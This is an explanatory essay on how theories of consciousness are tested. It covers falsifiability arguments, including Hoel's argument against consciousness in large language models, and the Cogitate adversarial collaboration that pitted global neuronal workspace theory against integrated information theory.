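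Such an assumption could affect an experiment. Suppose a face stays on a screen for a second and a half. A researcher who believes experience is a continuous stream will probably expect the viewer to experience the face the whole time, and look for brain activity that lasts as long. If the experience is intermittent, a theory could fail this test even though it was right about how experience arises.

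The disagreement long predates brain scanners. According to The Brains Blog's *Is Consciousness a "Stream"?*, the psychologist William James thought people experience the stream of consciousness as continuous even across gaps. The Buddhist philosophers of the Abhidharma tradition thought it was a series of separate moments that only seemed continuous to untrained observers. Both sides relied on careful introspection, so more introspection may not settle the disagreement.

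The phenomenon a theory sets out to explain may also be several phenomena. *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* (He) reports that even within conscious vision, the brain regions involved, the timing and the flow of information all vary with circumstances. It expresses doubt that a search for one general neural signature will succeed. *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness* (Ludwig, 2025) goes further and questions whether research should aim at a single general theory. Different circuits might do the same job, so there could still be a common principle, but a theorist who claims there is one has to say what the varied cases share.

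### Has theory run ahead of the data?

Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen think consciousness research needs better data more than it needs better versions of its theories. Goodale is a former president of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, and Owen is its president-elect. In "Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?" (*Neuron*, October 2026), they answer no, according to Highfield's (2026) sympathetic account, *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* Highfield is a friend and occasional co-author of Owen's.

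Critics complain that a theory's supporters can absorb almost any result. Supporters blame a negative finding on implementation, treat a contradictory one as a boundary condition, and stretch the meanings of words. The critics say the core claims are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively". They want a new kind of theory to grow out of solid data, as they say physics did after centuries of careful observation of falling bodies, planets and electrical currents.

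Their best example is Owen's own work. Twenty years ago, most doctors assumed that patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness, were aware of nothing. Owen's team scanned the brain of one of these patients while asking her to imagine playing tennis or moving through the rooms of her home. Her brain activity matched that of healthy volunteers. Some later patients could use the two tasks to answer yes-or-no questions. SciTechDaily's *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness* cites an estimate that about a quarter of unresponsive patients with severe brain injuries have hidden awareness. The team was asking a practical question, whether a scanner could detect awareness that bedside tests missed, and no grand theory had led anyone to look for it.

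Owen's result is a serious difficulty for van Rooij and Baggio, who argue that findings seldom add up unless a theory guides the search. Owen's team worked from a clinical problem rather than a theory. The result has already changed how people think about withdrawing care, and it will probably outlast most of the 200 theories. Beller and Bender (2017), in *Theory, the Final Frontier?*, describe a long-standing view that findings, not theories, are the lasting legacy of science, and Owen's result may be the best example.

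Even this experiment relied on some theory. Owen's team had to assume that someone who follows an instruction to imagine tennis is aware, which is a modest claim about how awareness relates to behaviour that most people would accept. The test also can't identify patients who are aware but unable to understand or follow the instruction. To judge whether such patients are aware, researchers need a theory of what awareness depends on. One famous success is also weak evidence for a general policy, because people tend to forget careful experiments that didn't lead to progress.

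Organisational research has rewarded people for proposing theories while giving them little reason to test them or work them out. In 2007 the management scholar Donald Hambrick complained that the leading journals expected every paper to contribute to theory, so researchers couldn't just report an important fact and leave others to explain it. That rule made proposing a new theory a better career move than testing an old one. Researchers who built simulations of behaviour at work, which is one way to work out a theory, also had trouble getting into the top journals.

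Goodale and Owen agree with Borsboom and colleagues more than their tone suggests, since both want theorists to start from well-established phenomena. The disagreement is over existing theories, which Fazekas and colleagues would take apart to reuse the pieces, while Goodale and Owen would mostly put them aside. Reusing the pieces seems better when they refer to something measurable, as signal strength does, but a term can't be reused if the theory's supporters can't say what it refers to.

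### How much can theorists do at a desk?

Theorists can define their terms, build a model, derive its consequences and look for contradictions without any new data. This needn't take long. The students on the Amsterdam course chose a topic, built a simulation and worked out what new phenomena to look for within about 160 hours. Highfield says the best-known joint test of IIT and GNWT took years and cost millions of dollars. Building a proper model of consciousness first makes sense if it might show that the experiment can't distinguish the theories, even if the model takes a hundred times as long as a student project.

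Some of the other work can use existing data. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* followed the five steps using records from a yearlong trial of a programme to encourage walking. The researchers sketched what might keep someone engaged from day to day, turned the sketch into equations, and estimated which influences mattered for each participant.

Following the steps doesn't guarantee a demanding test. *AI-Enhanced Continuing Professional Development as an Evolving Sociotechnical System* describes a framework for professional training. Its developers built it in the same five steps, then evaluated it with two simulated scenarios and one real case. A few such cases can show that a framework is usable, but they give it little chance to fail.

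Developing measures is the part of this work that most clearly needs new observations. To validate a test of awareness, researchers have to try it on people whose awareness they can establish another way, usually healthy adults who can describe their experience. Owen's team could interpret the patient's scan only because they had already scanned volunteers doing the same tasks.

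## Can a theory of consciousness be falsified at all?

Owen's team had to trust the healthy volunteers when they said they were imagining tennis. Every test of a theory of consciousness relies on something similar, because nobody can observe another person's experience directly. Some researchers think this makes theories of consciousness harder to test than other unfinished theories, and that developing them further won't solve the problem.

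Suppose a volunteer in a scanner looks at a red card. A theory of consciousness predicts the volunteer's experience from their brain activity, and the experimenter separately infers it from what the volunteer says or which button they press. Kleiner and Hoel count the theory as falsified if the inferred experience isn't one of those it predicts. But a mismatch could also mean that the inference was wrong, and the experimenter has no third source to show which is wrong.

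Physicists also compare a prediction with a measurement when they test whether a gas's temperature depends on the energy of its molecules. Kleiner and Hoel think this case is different because the temperature itself determines the thermometer's reading, whereas consciousness researchers assume that the brain's physical state produces both the scan and the report. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, objects that the thermometer's reading depends on the molecules too. The objection seems right. The important difference may just be that physicists agree on what a thermometer measures, while consciousness researchers don't agree on which systems' reports reveal an experience.

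### Same reports, different insides

Two imaginary machines watch a lamp for three seconds and then report whether it flashed an odd or an even number of times. The lamp flashes at most once a second. The looped machine has one part, which feeds its running answer back into itself every second and flips it whenever the lamp flashes. The chained machine has three parts, one for each second. Each part flips the answer if the lamp flashes during its second and passes it to the next part, and nothing travels back. The two machines' reports match for each of the eight possible sequences of flashes.

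Nobody thinks either machine is conscious, but the same method works on larger networks. Adding layers can "unfold" a network with feedback into one without it, though the result may be enormous. Even the chained machine would need 3,600 parts to monitor the lamp for an hour. According to IIT, a network with no feedback has a Φ of zero and so isn't conscious, however it behaves. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) concludes that nobody can test IIT's predictions directly, because the feedback the theory requires needn't accompany any particular behaviour.

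In 2019 Adrien Doerig and three colleagues used unfolding to argue against IIT and similar theories, such as Victor Lamme's, that make consciousness depend on feedback. Usher, Negro and colleagues quote the argument's four premises in *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023). First, scientists rely on physical measurements, which in consciousness research they base on subjects' reports. Second, for any system with feedback, there is a system without feedback that responds to every input in the same way. Third, researchers can't tell two such systems apart by experiment without looking inside them. Fourth, researchers can't treat any kind of brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to find out which kind matters.

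If supporters of IIT accept that the unfolded system could be conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, Doerig and colleagues conclude, no evidence could bear on their claim and the theory isn't scientific.

### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel's argument, which doesn't depend on feedback, assumes that the theory is "minimally informative", meaning that for any prediction it makes, there is some other case in which it would make an incompatible one. This excludes only theories that make the same prediction in every case. The argument also assumes that prediction and inference are independent, so that a system's insides could differ in whatever way is relevant to the theory while its report stayed the same.

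Suppose a system reports "I see red". Because the theory is informative, it would predict something incompatible, perhaps green or no experience at all, for some system with different insides. Because prediction and inference are independent, a system with those insides could still report seeing red. The experimenter would infer red for both systems, but the theory would predict red for at most one, so either the theory or the inference must be wrong about at least one of them. The same reasoning applies to every other report, so Kleiner and Hoel conclude that the theory is already false unless every inference is wrong. The argument only requires that someone could build the second system.

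Supporters might try to avoid this problem by tying the theory to the report. Behaviourists, for instance, hold that being conscious simply is behaving in certain ways, so their predictions can't differ from what an experimenter infers from behaviour. Kleiner and Hoel call prediction and inference "strictly dependent" when the report alone determines the data that the theory uses. They prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to refute, because someone who knew only which reports the experiment could produce could tell, without running it, whether any of them conflicted with the theory.

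They think this arguably applies to GNWT, if its supporters say that consciousness just is the information available for report. But supporters also claim that conscious perception involves a sudden spread of activity across the brain. A volunteer who reliably reported seeing things without that activity would count against this claim, so it isn't trivial. It still faces the substitution argument, since some other system might give the same reports without such activity. Whether GNWT is untestable or vulnerable to the substitution argument therefore depends on which claim its supporters treat as central.

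A theory could avoid both problems if its predictions were connected to reports without being fixed by them. Kleiner and Hoel call this "lenient dependency". In 2021 they knew of no theory or method of testing that had it.

### Which premise to reject

Usher and colleagues argue that researchers can have evidence of consciousness without a report. If an alert person looks straight at a bright, isolated shape, an experimenter can infer without asking that the person sees it, because the experimenter would see it in the same position. When researchers rely on a report, they should have no reason to suspect a lie, the person's means of expression should be undamaged, and the person should resemble us in relevant ways, such as brain structure. A robot without feedback fails the last condition. Even within the human brain, the cerebellum works largely without feedback and seems to have no particular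 role in consciousness.

If this reply is right, researchers can use facts about the brain when they infer an experience. Independence then fails, because replacing a system's insides changes the evidence about what it experiences. But supporters of IIT might then be assuming that feedback matters in order to show that it does. Usher and colleagues answer that researchers can briefly disrupt feedback in part of their own brains and notice whether their experience changes. That would be a fair test of whether feedback matters in humans, but it wouldn't show whether a robot that had never had any feedback was conscious.

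They also argue that Doerig's reasoning would make much of cognitive science unscientific, although the field has made obvious progress. Many of its theories are about inner procedures, and different procedures can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a program could add seven to a number and subtract it again before doing anything else, and nobody could tell from its answers. Kleiner and Hoel agree that the problem extends well beyond IIT, but they count this against the theories.

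Another option is to test theories only on humans. This rejects the assumption that the same report justifies the same inference no matter who or what gives it, and the proof depends on that assumption. Kleiner and Hoel object that the behaviour of an octopus would then carry no information about consciousness, which is hard to believe. But researchers can give an octopus's behaviour some weight, though less than a human's, because octopuses resemble us in some ways.

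Kleiner and Hoel add that substitutions may exist even within human brains, since magnetic pulses can alter a brain's activity, perhaps without altering the person's report. That is a reasonable suspicion, but someone would have to find such a case for each theory. Finding one would take an ordinary experiment, so the theory would not have been falsified before anyone tested it.

Supporters of IIT often appeal to its explanatory value. Hendren (2026), in *The consciousness-first commitment of integrated information theory*, argues that experience is the one thing we know immediately, and that we infer everything else from within it. An explanation of experience should therefore meet different standards from an explanation of water. On this view, the proof is correct, but a theory doesn't stand or fall by whether its predictions match reports. Kleiner and Hoel reply that reflecting on experience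 could replace testing only if it led to a single possible theory, and so far it hasn't.

They also argue that a programme with guaranteed counterexamples must be degenerating in Lakatos's sense, but this doesn't follow. Lakatos judged programmes by whether their revisions led to new facts, and researchers could keep using IIT to discover new facts about human brains while no one had built the counterexamples.

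One objection is that the substituted systems are hypothetical. Kleiner and Hoel require systems that someone could build in principle, and critics doubt that these exist in the cases that matter. Usher and colleagues aren't convinced that every network with feedback has an equivalent without it. *Time consciousness* points out that the unfolding argument divides time into separate steps, as the lamp machines do, and experience may not work that way. The lamp machines show that substitution is easy for very small systems, but nobody would treat these machines' reports as evidence of experience. We do trust human reports, but nobody knows how to build a substitute for a human brain.

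Ganesh accepts that the systems could exist but denies that the theory's predictions would have to change. On a functionalist theory, a mental state depends on how it relates to inputs, outputs and other states. Both lamp machines have a state that means "odd so far", so a theory based only on such states does not distinguish between them. Hoel later replied that this makes the theory trivial, since Ganesh's definition gives the same states to any two systems with the same inputs and outputs. A functionalist could avoid that by also taking the procedure into account, but would then face the substitution argument again.

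### Hoel's testability-first programme

Hoel has since built a research programme on these constraints. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2026, first posted in December 2025), he proposes to work out what any testable theory of consciousness must be like and discard the theories that don't qualify. He knows of no theory that experiments have ruled out in the past two decades, even though there are now hundreds of theories. In *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, written for a general audience in The Intrinsic Perspective, he compares the method to drawing the negative space around consciousness. He has founded a non-profit institute, Bicameral Labs, to pursue this work.

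His main result so far concerns language models whose internal connections stay fixed while people use them. The argument goes as follows:

1. A lookup table simply lists a reply to every possible input. A theory could call it conscious only because of its replies, which are also the experimenter's evidence, so the theory would be trivial. Hoel assumes that trivial theories are false, and concludes that the table isn't conscious.
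2. A very wide network with only one layer between input and output could give practically the same replies as the language model, and a lookup table could give the same replies as that network.
3. A theory that calls the model conscious, but not the table, must rely on some property that disappears along the way, such as having many layers.
4. The replies don't change along the way, so what an experimenter infers from them doesn't either. A theory whose predictions do change will contradict the inference somewhere, which makes it false.
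5. So no informative, testable theory can call the language model conscious, and Hoel concludes that it isn't.

He uses a similar argument against theories based on a system's program rather than its wiring. For anything a computer can do, there is a shortest program that does it. If a theory's verdict on that program differs from its verdict on the one actually running, the two verdicts can't both match the replies, which are the same for both programs. If the verdicts never differ, someone could work them out from the replies alone, and the theory is trivial.

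Hoel thinks humans may escape his disproof because they learn continually. A fixed lookup table can imitate a person at one moment, but it can't change its answer to a question after a new experience, as a person can. Someone could give the table the whole conversation so far along with each question, as happens with language models, but Hoel regards that as a different input, so he doesn't count the table as a true substitute. A theory that relies on learning must require it at every moment of consciousness, because a fixed substitute could replace the system whenever learning stopped. Hoel presents continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and says his disproof doesn't rule out consciousness in the same way while a model is being trained.

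### Objections to the disproof

The lookup table is easy to criticise because it would be so large. If a language model recognises 50,000 different words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 words, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* argues that even a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy couldn't build the table. Hoel replies that the methods for converting a language model into each substitute are known, and could perhaps already be used on a small enough model. This makes the substitutes better defined than any substitute for a brain, but the table for a full-sized model is still only theoretical.

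A blog post, *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that the proof simply assumes the falsity of illusionism and of interactionist dualism, the view that a non-physical mind has physical effects. The post gives the analogy of nineteenth-century researchers who study ghosts by collecting reports from spirit mediums. A sceptic suggests that there are no ghosts and that psychology explains the reports, but the others reject this because it would leave them without an informative theory of ghosts. Hoel replied in the comments that both views are extreme, and that language models wouldn't be conscious on either. He may be right, but then the conclusion depends on more than the demand for a testable theory.

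The last step is the weakest. The same blogger's follow-up, *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, points out that there may be no falsifiable theory of which systems compute, yet nobody concludes that language models don't compute. Hoel acknowledges that he is assuming an informative theory of consciousness exists. Without that assumption, he would conclude only that no informative theory could imply that these models are conscious. Even with it, the theory would have to cover every conscious system, and a theory could be informative and true of humans without implying anything about machines.

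In a 2026 reply to Hoel, Michael Cerullo attacked the exemption for humans. According to The Unfinishable Map's *Hoel's Disproof of LLM Consciousness*, Cerullo sees no principled difference between storing history in a system's connections and storing it in the text the system receives. Hoel's defence of learning also contains a tension. To show that a theory based on learning isn't trivial, he describes two systems that behave identically now but have learned different things, so the theory makes different predictions about them, yet he counted pairs like this against every other theory. Hoel could answer that a longer test would reveal what each system had learned. But then supporters of other theories may ask for longer tests too, at least where the difference they care about would eventually show in behaviour.

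### What more development can't fix

Even if Hoel's disproof fails, the dilemma it rests on can save researchers some experiments. If a theory defines consciousness as whatever people can report, a short analysis will show that no report could conflict with it. To make the theory testable, its supporters have to add a claim that could turn out to be wrong, as GNWT's supporters do when they predict what should happen in the brain. More data or a better scanner won't help without such a claim.

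IIT's precision made the problem easier to see. Critics could work out that an unfolded network has a Φ of zero because the theory includes a formula. Many rival theories are stated too loosely for anyone to do the same, which doesn't count in their favour. But refining the formula won't allow an experimenter to determine whether the unfolded network feels anything. That would require a better way to detect experience, which theorists can't supply just by working on the theory.

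Researchers may be able to develop a test for consciousness gradually. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, describes how people first judged temperature by touch, then noticed that liquids expand when they feel hotter. They used this to build thermometers, which eventually became reliable enough to correct the sense of touch. Similarly, researchers could start with people whose reports everyone trusts and look for abilities that accompany conscious perception, such as quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. If fish had the same abilities, and lost them under the conditions that remove them in humans, that would be some evidence that fish are conscious.

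McKilliam isn't confident that this will work. Temperature turned out to be one thing, whereas the signs of consciousness may belong to several processes. Researchers also disagree about how much weight each sign deserves. In doubtful cases they may rely on the theories they already favour, and testing could then increase their disagreement.

Asking for predictions about healthy adults is reasonable for now, because nearly everyone accepts their reports. A theory's supporters should also say in advance which other systems' reports they would count as evidence. If they dismiss a robot's reports because it has no feedback, they can't later cite the reports of a robot with feedback as support for the theory.

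## What was learned when two theories of consciousness were tested against each other?

Between 2001 and 2019, researchers published hundreds of brain experiments that they connected to a theory of consciousness, but few put a theory at much risk. Yaron and colleagues collected 412 of these experiments, from 365 papers that discussed at least one of four leading theories, including GNWT, IIT and Lamme's local recurrence theory. Only 15% challenged a theory. In 41%, the researchers brought in the theory afterwards to interpret their findings, while 35% set out to test its predictions. 7% compared the predictions of two or more theories. Cleeremans, in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, points out that the vast majority of the studies mention a single theory, and says they are "simply meant to be confirmatory".

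An experiment's method also helped predict which theory it would support. A computer program that knew only the method was right about 80% of the time, compared with 68% for guesses based on how often each theory won support. For example, 79% of the experiments supporting IIT compared whole states, such as being awake and being under anaesthesia, while 97% of those supporting Lamme's theory looked at the experience of particular things. Cleeremans thinks this needn't be bias, because the theories may be about different aspects of consciousness. Either way, supporters of one theory seldom ran experiments for which a rival theory predicted a different result. Researchers who set out to test a prediction were more likely to end up challenging the theory.

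### Agreeing on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design a study together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. The Templeton World Charity Foundation set up five of these for theories of consciousness. The first, Cogitate, tested global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) against integrated information theory (IIT). *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. Stanislas Dehaene endorsed it for GNWT, and Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi endorsed it for IIT. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data, and reported the results of the first experiment in *Nature* in April 2025.

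Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a proposal about how the brain implements it. IIT's core concerns integrated information, and GNWT's concerns broadcasting through a workspace. Nobody knew how to test either core directly, so the teams tested the proposals about the brain. GNWT's supporters think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to broadcasting. IIT's supporters expect Φ, the measure of integrated information, to be highest mainly towards the back, where the neurons form grid-like networks.

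The experiment had 256 participants. Researchers scanned 120 with fMRI, which locates brain activity well but is slow. They recorded 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment but locates their sources less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes measure both the place and timing of activity precisely, but they cover only the areas where doctors had medical reasons to put them. At least two laboratories used each method. For fMRI and MEG, the researchers developed their analyses on a third of the data, then ran them unchanged on the rest.

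Participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like symbols, and pressed a button when they saw one of two targets. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Most pictures weren't targets, and half of them belonged to categories irrelevant to the current task. This helped the researchers separate seeing a picture from deciding what to do about it. The pictures were also easy to see, so a faint image couldn't explain a missing brain response. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people had seen the irrelevant pictures too.

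The rivals agreed on three questions:

| Question | GNWT's prediction | IIT's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry information about the picture? | In the prefrontal cortex as well as further back | Mostly in the back, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | The back carried more, and the prefrontal cortex lacked some features |
| How long does the activity last? | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | As long as the picture does, in the back | Some lasting activity in the back, but no second prefrontal burst |
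| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | Specialised and early visual areas, for as long as the picture lasts | The agreed measure supported neither |

### What the recordings showed

To find out where the brain carries information about a picture, the researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. The program was right more than 95% of the time using electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70% of the time using electrodes in the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Supporters of both theories could accept these results.

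The results for face direction were a bigger problem for GNWT. The program could identify which way a face was pointing from recordings of the back of the brain, but not from electrode or fMRI recordings of the prefrontal cortex. With MEG recordings of the prefrontal cortex, it was right 35% of the time, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing, and some of that signal may have spread from further back. People looking at a face see which way it points, so if the prefrontal cortex helps to broadcast everything a person is conscious of, that information should have been there.

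Giving the program prefrontal activity as well didn't improve its results. IIT's supporters had predicted this, but the result also fits GNWT, because a workspace can broadcast information without adding any. The two sides had also agreed that location wasn't critical for IIT, which is about the effects neurons have on each other rather than what an outsider can read from them. IIT's supporters therefore risked little on this question.

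On timing, 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain (under 4%) recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown. The agreed criteria required only that such activity exist and carry information about the picture, so IIT passed. But the success was incomplete, because information about which way a face was pointing faded from the back of the brain after half a second, even when the face was still on the screen.

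GNWT did worse. Its supporters had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared, a return to normal while the person kept looking, and another burst after the picture vanished. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when pictures appeared, but none of the 655 showed the full pattern. The same analysis found the pattern at 10 electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. A search with looser timing found only one prefrontal electrode, and its responses came earlier than predicted. Ferrante and colleagues call this the most substantial challenge to GNWT, because replacing a face with a blank screen obviously changes what someone sees.

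Neither theory's prediction held up in the synchronisation test, which measured whether the rhythms of activity in two brain areas kept a steady relationship. IIT required lasting synchrony between specialised and early visual areas, but the researchers found only early, brief synchrony in slow rhythms, and most of it was a by-product of both areas responding to the same picture. The test also didn't show the link with the prefrontal cortex that GNWT predicted. A different measure, based on whether activity in two areas rises and falls together, did show a brief link in the electrode data at about the time GNWT predicted. The researchers added this analysis after the agreed one had failed, so it is a reason to do another test but much weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

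### What each side replied

Replying for IIT, Melanie Boly, Koch and Tononi concluded that the results supported the theory's overall claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. The experiment can't show that, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex and there was no condition in which people failed to see the pictures. The results show where information was available, but not which activity made anyone conscious of it.

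Proponents of integrated information theory accepted that the data didn't support their prediction about synchronisation, but doubted that the experiment had tested it properly. Their strongest objection was that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that Ferrante and colleagues had relaxed the rule for choosing electrodes after registering it. That probably didn't matter much, because the original rule gave similar results. The shortage of electrodes is more serious, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge it. MEG and fMRI don't have such gaps in coverage, but MEG blurs neighbouring areas together and fMRI is too slow to follow fast rhythms.

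The IIT supporters also suggested that the synchrony might be at lower frequencies than the analysis emphasised. *No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) found that the documents are inconsistent about which frequencies the prediction covered. The registered table of pass and fail criteria didn't require any particular frequency, while the published article describes IIT as predicting fast gamma rhythms. The table also required the effect for pictures of every duration, but the detailed analysis plans left out pictures shown for half a second. Despite hundreds of pages of preparation, the two sides hadn't settled exactly what would count as a success. The inconsistency over frequency may not have changed the verdict, since the slow synchrony was too brief to satisfy the prediction anyway.

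Dehaene treated the prefrontal response to new pictures, and the link found in the later analysis, as confirming GNWT. He attributed the failures to electrode placement and coarse signals. Electrode placement is not a very convincing explanation for the missing second burst, because the same prefrontal recordings showed strong responses when pictures appeared.

Dehaene had a better objection when he questioned both sides' assumption that people experience a picture for as long as it is on the screen. Someone waiting for a target may lose interest in an irrelevant face within half a second and hardly notice it disappear. GNWT's prediction depended on people noticing, and this condition was stated before the results were known. Melloni and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GNWT predicts a burst at the end of a picture "if this offset is consciously detected". The memory test couldn't establish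 whether the condition was met, because remembering a picture doesn't show that someone noticed it disappear. Supporters who thought the condition might fail should have asked for a check before the experiment. Without one, the missing burst is good evidence against the combination of GNWT and the assumption that people noticed the pictures disappear, but weaker evidence against GNWT alone.

### How much of each theory was at stake?

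Dehaene also pointed out that the experiment hadn't tested Φ or the rest of IIT's mathematics, but it hadn't directly tested the idea of a global workspace either. Tononi and Koch could keep the core of their theory by deciding that Φ was highest somewhere else, and Dehaene could keep the core of his by deciding that the workspace relied less on the prefrontal cortex.

Negro thinks this is how testing normally works and no reason to dismiss the experiment. He uses Lakatos's picture of a theory, in which auxiliary assumptions surround the central claims, to trace how IIT's supporters get from the central claims to the auxiliary assumptions. They start with the essential properties of experience and the claim that consciousness is integrated information. They need mathematics to turn this into a definite quantity, then anatomy to work out which part of the brain has the most of it, and then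 further assumptions about what electrodes and scanners can detect. According to Chis-Ciure, Negro judges all three Cogitate predictions quite peripheral because they rely on so many of these assumptions.

Negro also denies that the test was severe in Deborah Mayo's sense, which requires a result that would be very unlikely if the theory were false. Supporters of several other theories expect the prefrontal cortex to be involved in consciousness, and Lamme's supporters expect activity in the sensory areas to be enough. If IIT were false and Lamme's theory true, the recordings from the back of the brain might look much the same. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that a failed prediction about the prefrontal cortex counts against every theory that shares it, so the experiment tested a type of prediction more than it tested GNWT. Such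 a test is more useful for learning where to look in the brain than for choosing between theories that agree about where to look.

Two years later, *Prediction maps as a gateway to better understand and test scientific theories* (Negro, Elbaz and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more systematic way to decide which predictions matter. The paper represents a theory as a network, with its claims and predictions as points and the inferences between them as arrows, and calculates how central each point is. One measure is PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. A prediction scores highly if it draws on many claims that are themselves well connected. On the paper's map of IIT, the prediction about synchronisation at the back of the brain has the highest PageRank (0.049) of any prediction about neural activity.

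Negro first called this prediction peripheral, but his team later ranked it as the most important neural prediction to test. These judgements are compatible because the prediction, though far from IIT's central claims, depends on much of the theory, and every other neural prediction is also some distance from those claims. The ranking is a good reason to repeat the synchronisation test with more electrodes in the right place. But a high score doesn't show which claim to give up if the prediction fails. The scores also depend on how someone draws the map, and Negro and colleagues acknowledge that their maps leave out some auxiliary assumptions.

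### Claiming a success for the whole theory

Because a theory's core is some distance from its predictions, supporters can credit the whole theory when a prediction succeeds and blame the electrodes used to test it when it fails. Chis-Ciure compares this to a ratchet, because the theory's reputation can only rise. To prevent this, he proposes that a success should support only the parts of a theory that a failure would have counted against. If a failure would have counted only against IIT's proposal about the brain, then a success can support that proposal but not the claim that consciousness is integrated information.

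The rule has a basis in probability theory. Suppose a result E is more likely if some claim K is true than if its rival H is true:

P(E | K) > P(E | H)

Either E happens or it doesn't, so under each hypothesis the two probabilities add up to 1. The probability of not getting E is therefore 1 − P(E | K) if the claim is true and 1 − P(E | H) if the rival is true. The first is smaller, so failing to get E is more likely if the rival is true, and it counts against the claim.

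The same holds when there are more than two possible results. In this example, the claim is IIT's proposal about synchronisation, and the probabilities are invented:

| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the rival is true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting synchrony | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Brief synchrony | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| No synchrony | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0 |

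Each column of probabilities adds up to 1, so the differences between them must add up to 0. If one result favours the claim, at least one other must favour the rival. A supporter of IIT might say that no result of this experiment could count against the claim that consciousness is integrated information. The two columns for that claim would then have to be identical, so lasting synchrony wouldn't support it either.

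A failure can still count less than a success. Suppose a theory gives a surprising result a 10% chance, because several doubtful assumptions also have to hold, and its rival gives it a 1% chance. If the result appears, the odds on the theory against its rival become ten times higher. If it doesn't, they fall by only about 9%, since 0.90 divided by 0.99 is about 0.91. A supporter who gave the success a lot of weight and the failure very little would be reasoning correctly. Chis-Ciure accepts this and asks only that some possible result would have counted against whatever the supporter says the success supports.

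Nobody in consciousness research can fill in a table like this for Φ or the global workspace, so Chis-Ciure needs a further argument to apply the rule to public statements. He argues that what a test is about can't depend on its result. If Cogitate would have tested IIT's core had the theory's predictions succeeded, it also tested the core when they failed. He therefore wants supporters to write down before an experiment which part of the theory each result would count for or against. They may revise the theory freely afterwards, but the old version's failure stays on the record, and any part they changed needs its own support.

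The rule limits what both camps can claim from Cogitate. If the data are good enough, the missing synchrony counts only against IIT's proposal about connections at the back of the brain. If Boly, Koch and Tononi are right about the electrodes, it doesn't count even against that. But if the test had succeeded, they could have claimed it as support for Φ without contradicting the registered documents. Dehaene did something similar when he said that the experiment left IIT's core untested but confirmed the workspace. He would be entitled to claim that confirmation only if he had said beforehand that a missing response to new pictures would count against the workspace itself, and not just against the prefrontal cortex's role in it.

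The rule takes little effort to follow and would make exaggerated claims easier to spot, but it can't make a test more informative. Supporters could announce that a result would count against their central claim, but choose a result they think will almost certainly never happen. They also have to know which of their claims are central and how each one leads to the prediction, and people with an unfinished theory often don't. Trying to fill in Chis-Ciure's form would at least show them what they still have to work out.

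### The tests that followed

Cogitate included a second experiment from the start. It uses a distracting task to make people miss some pictures, so researchers can compare brain activity when someone does and doesn't see the same thing. This comparison would fill one of the main gaps in the first experiment, and Dehaene had argued that a proper evaluation should wait for the second. When the first results came out in 2025, idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025) reported that the team was finalising the second experiment, and Radboud University said the analysis was under way.

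Another of the five collaborations is testing GNWT and IIT on macaques and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published the plan, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, in February 2026, before any results. The researchers will record from individual neurons, which Cogitate couldn't do. They will also interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in macaques and light that silences neurons in mice, and check whether information about a sight or sound survives further back in the brain. This tests whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary more directly than looking for information in it does. However, animals can't describe what they experience. The researchers assume that the animals are conscious of the sights and sounds because these are strong and last a long time.

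The plan also shows how GNWT has changed. In 2023 its supporters predicted a burst when a picture vanished, if the person noticed, and Cogitate made this a test that GNWT could fail. Gibbons and colleagues now say that such a burst is "not a direct prediction" of GNWT, for the same reason, and list it as only a weak commitment. GNWT's supporters had also said that the brain could store the picture in a silent, non-conscious form while the person went on looking at it. In the new plan, the workspace actively maintains the picture for as long as the animal is conscious of it.

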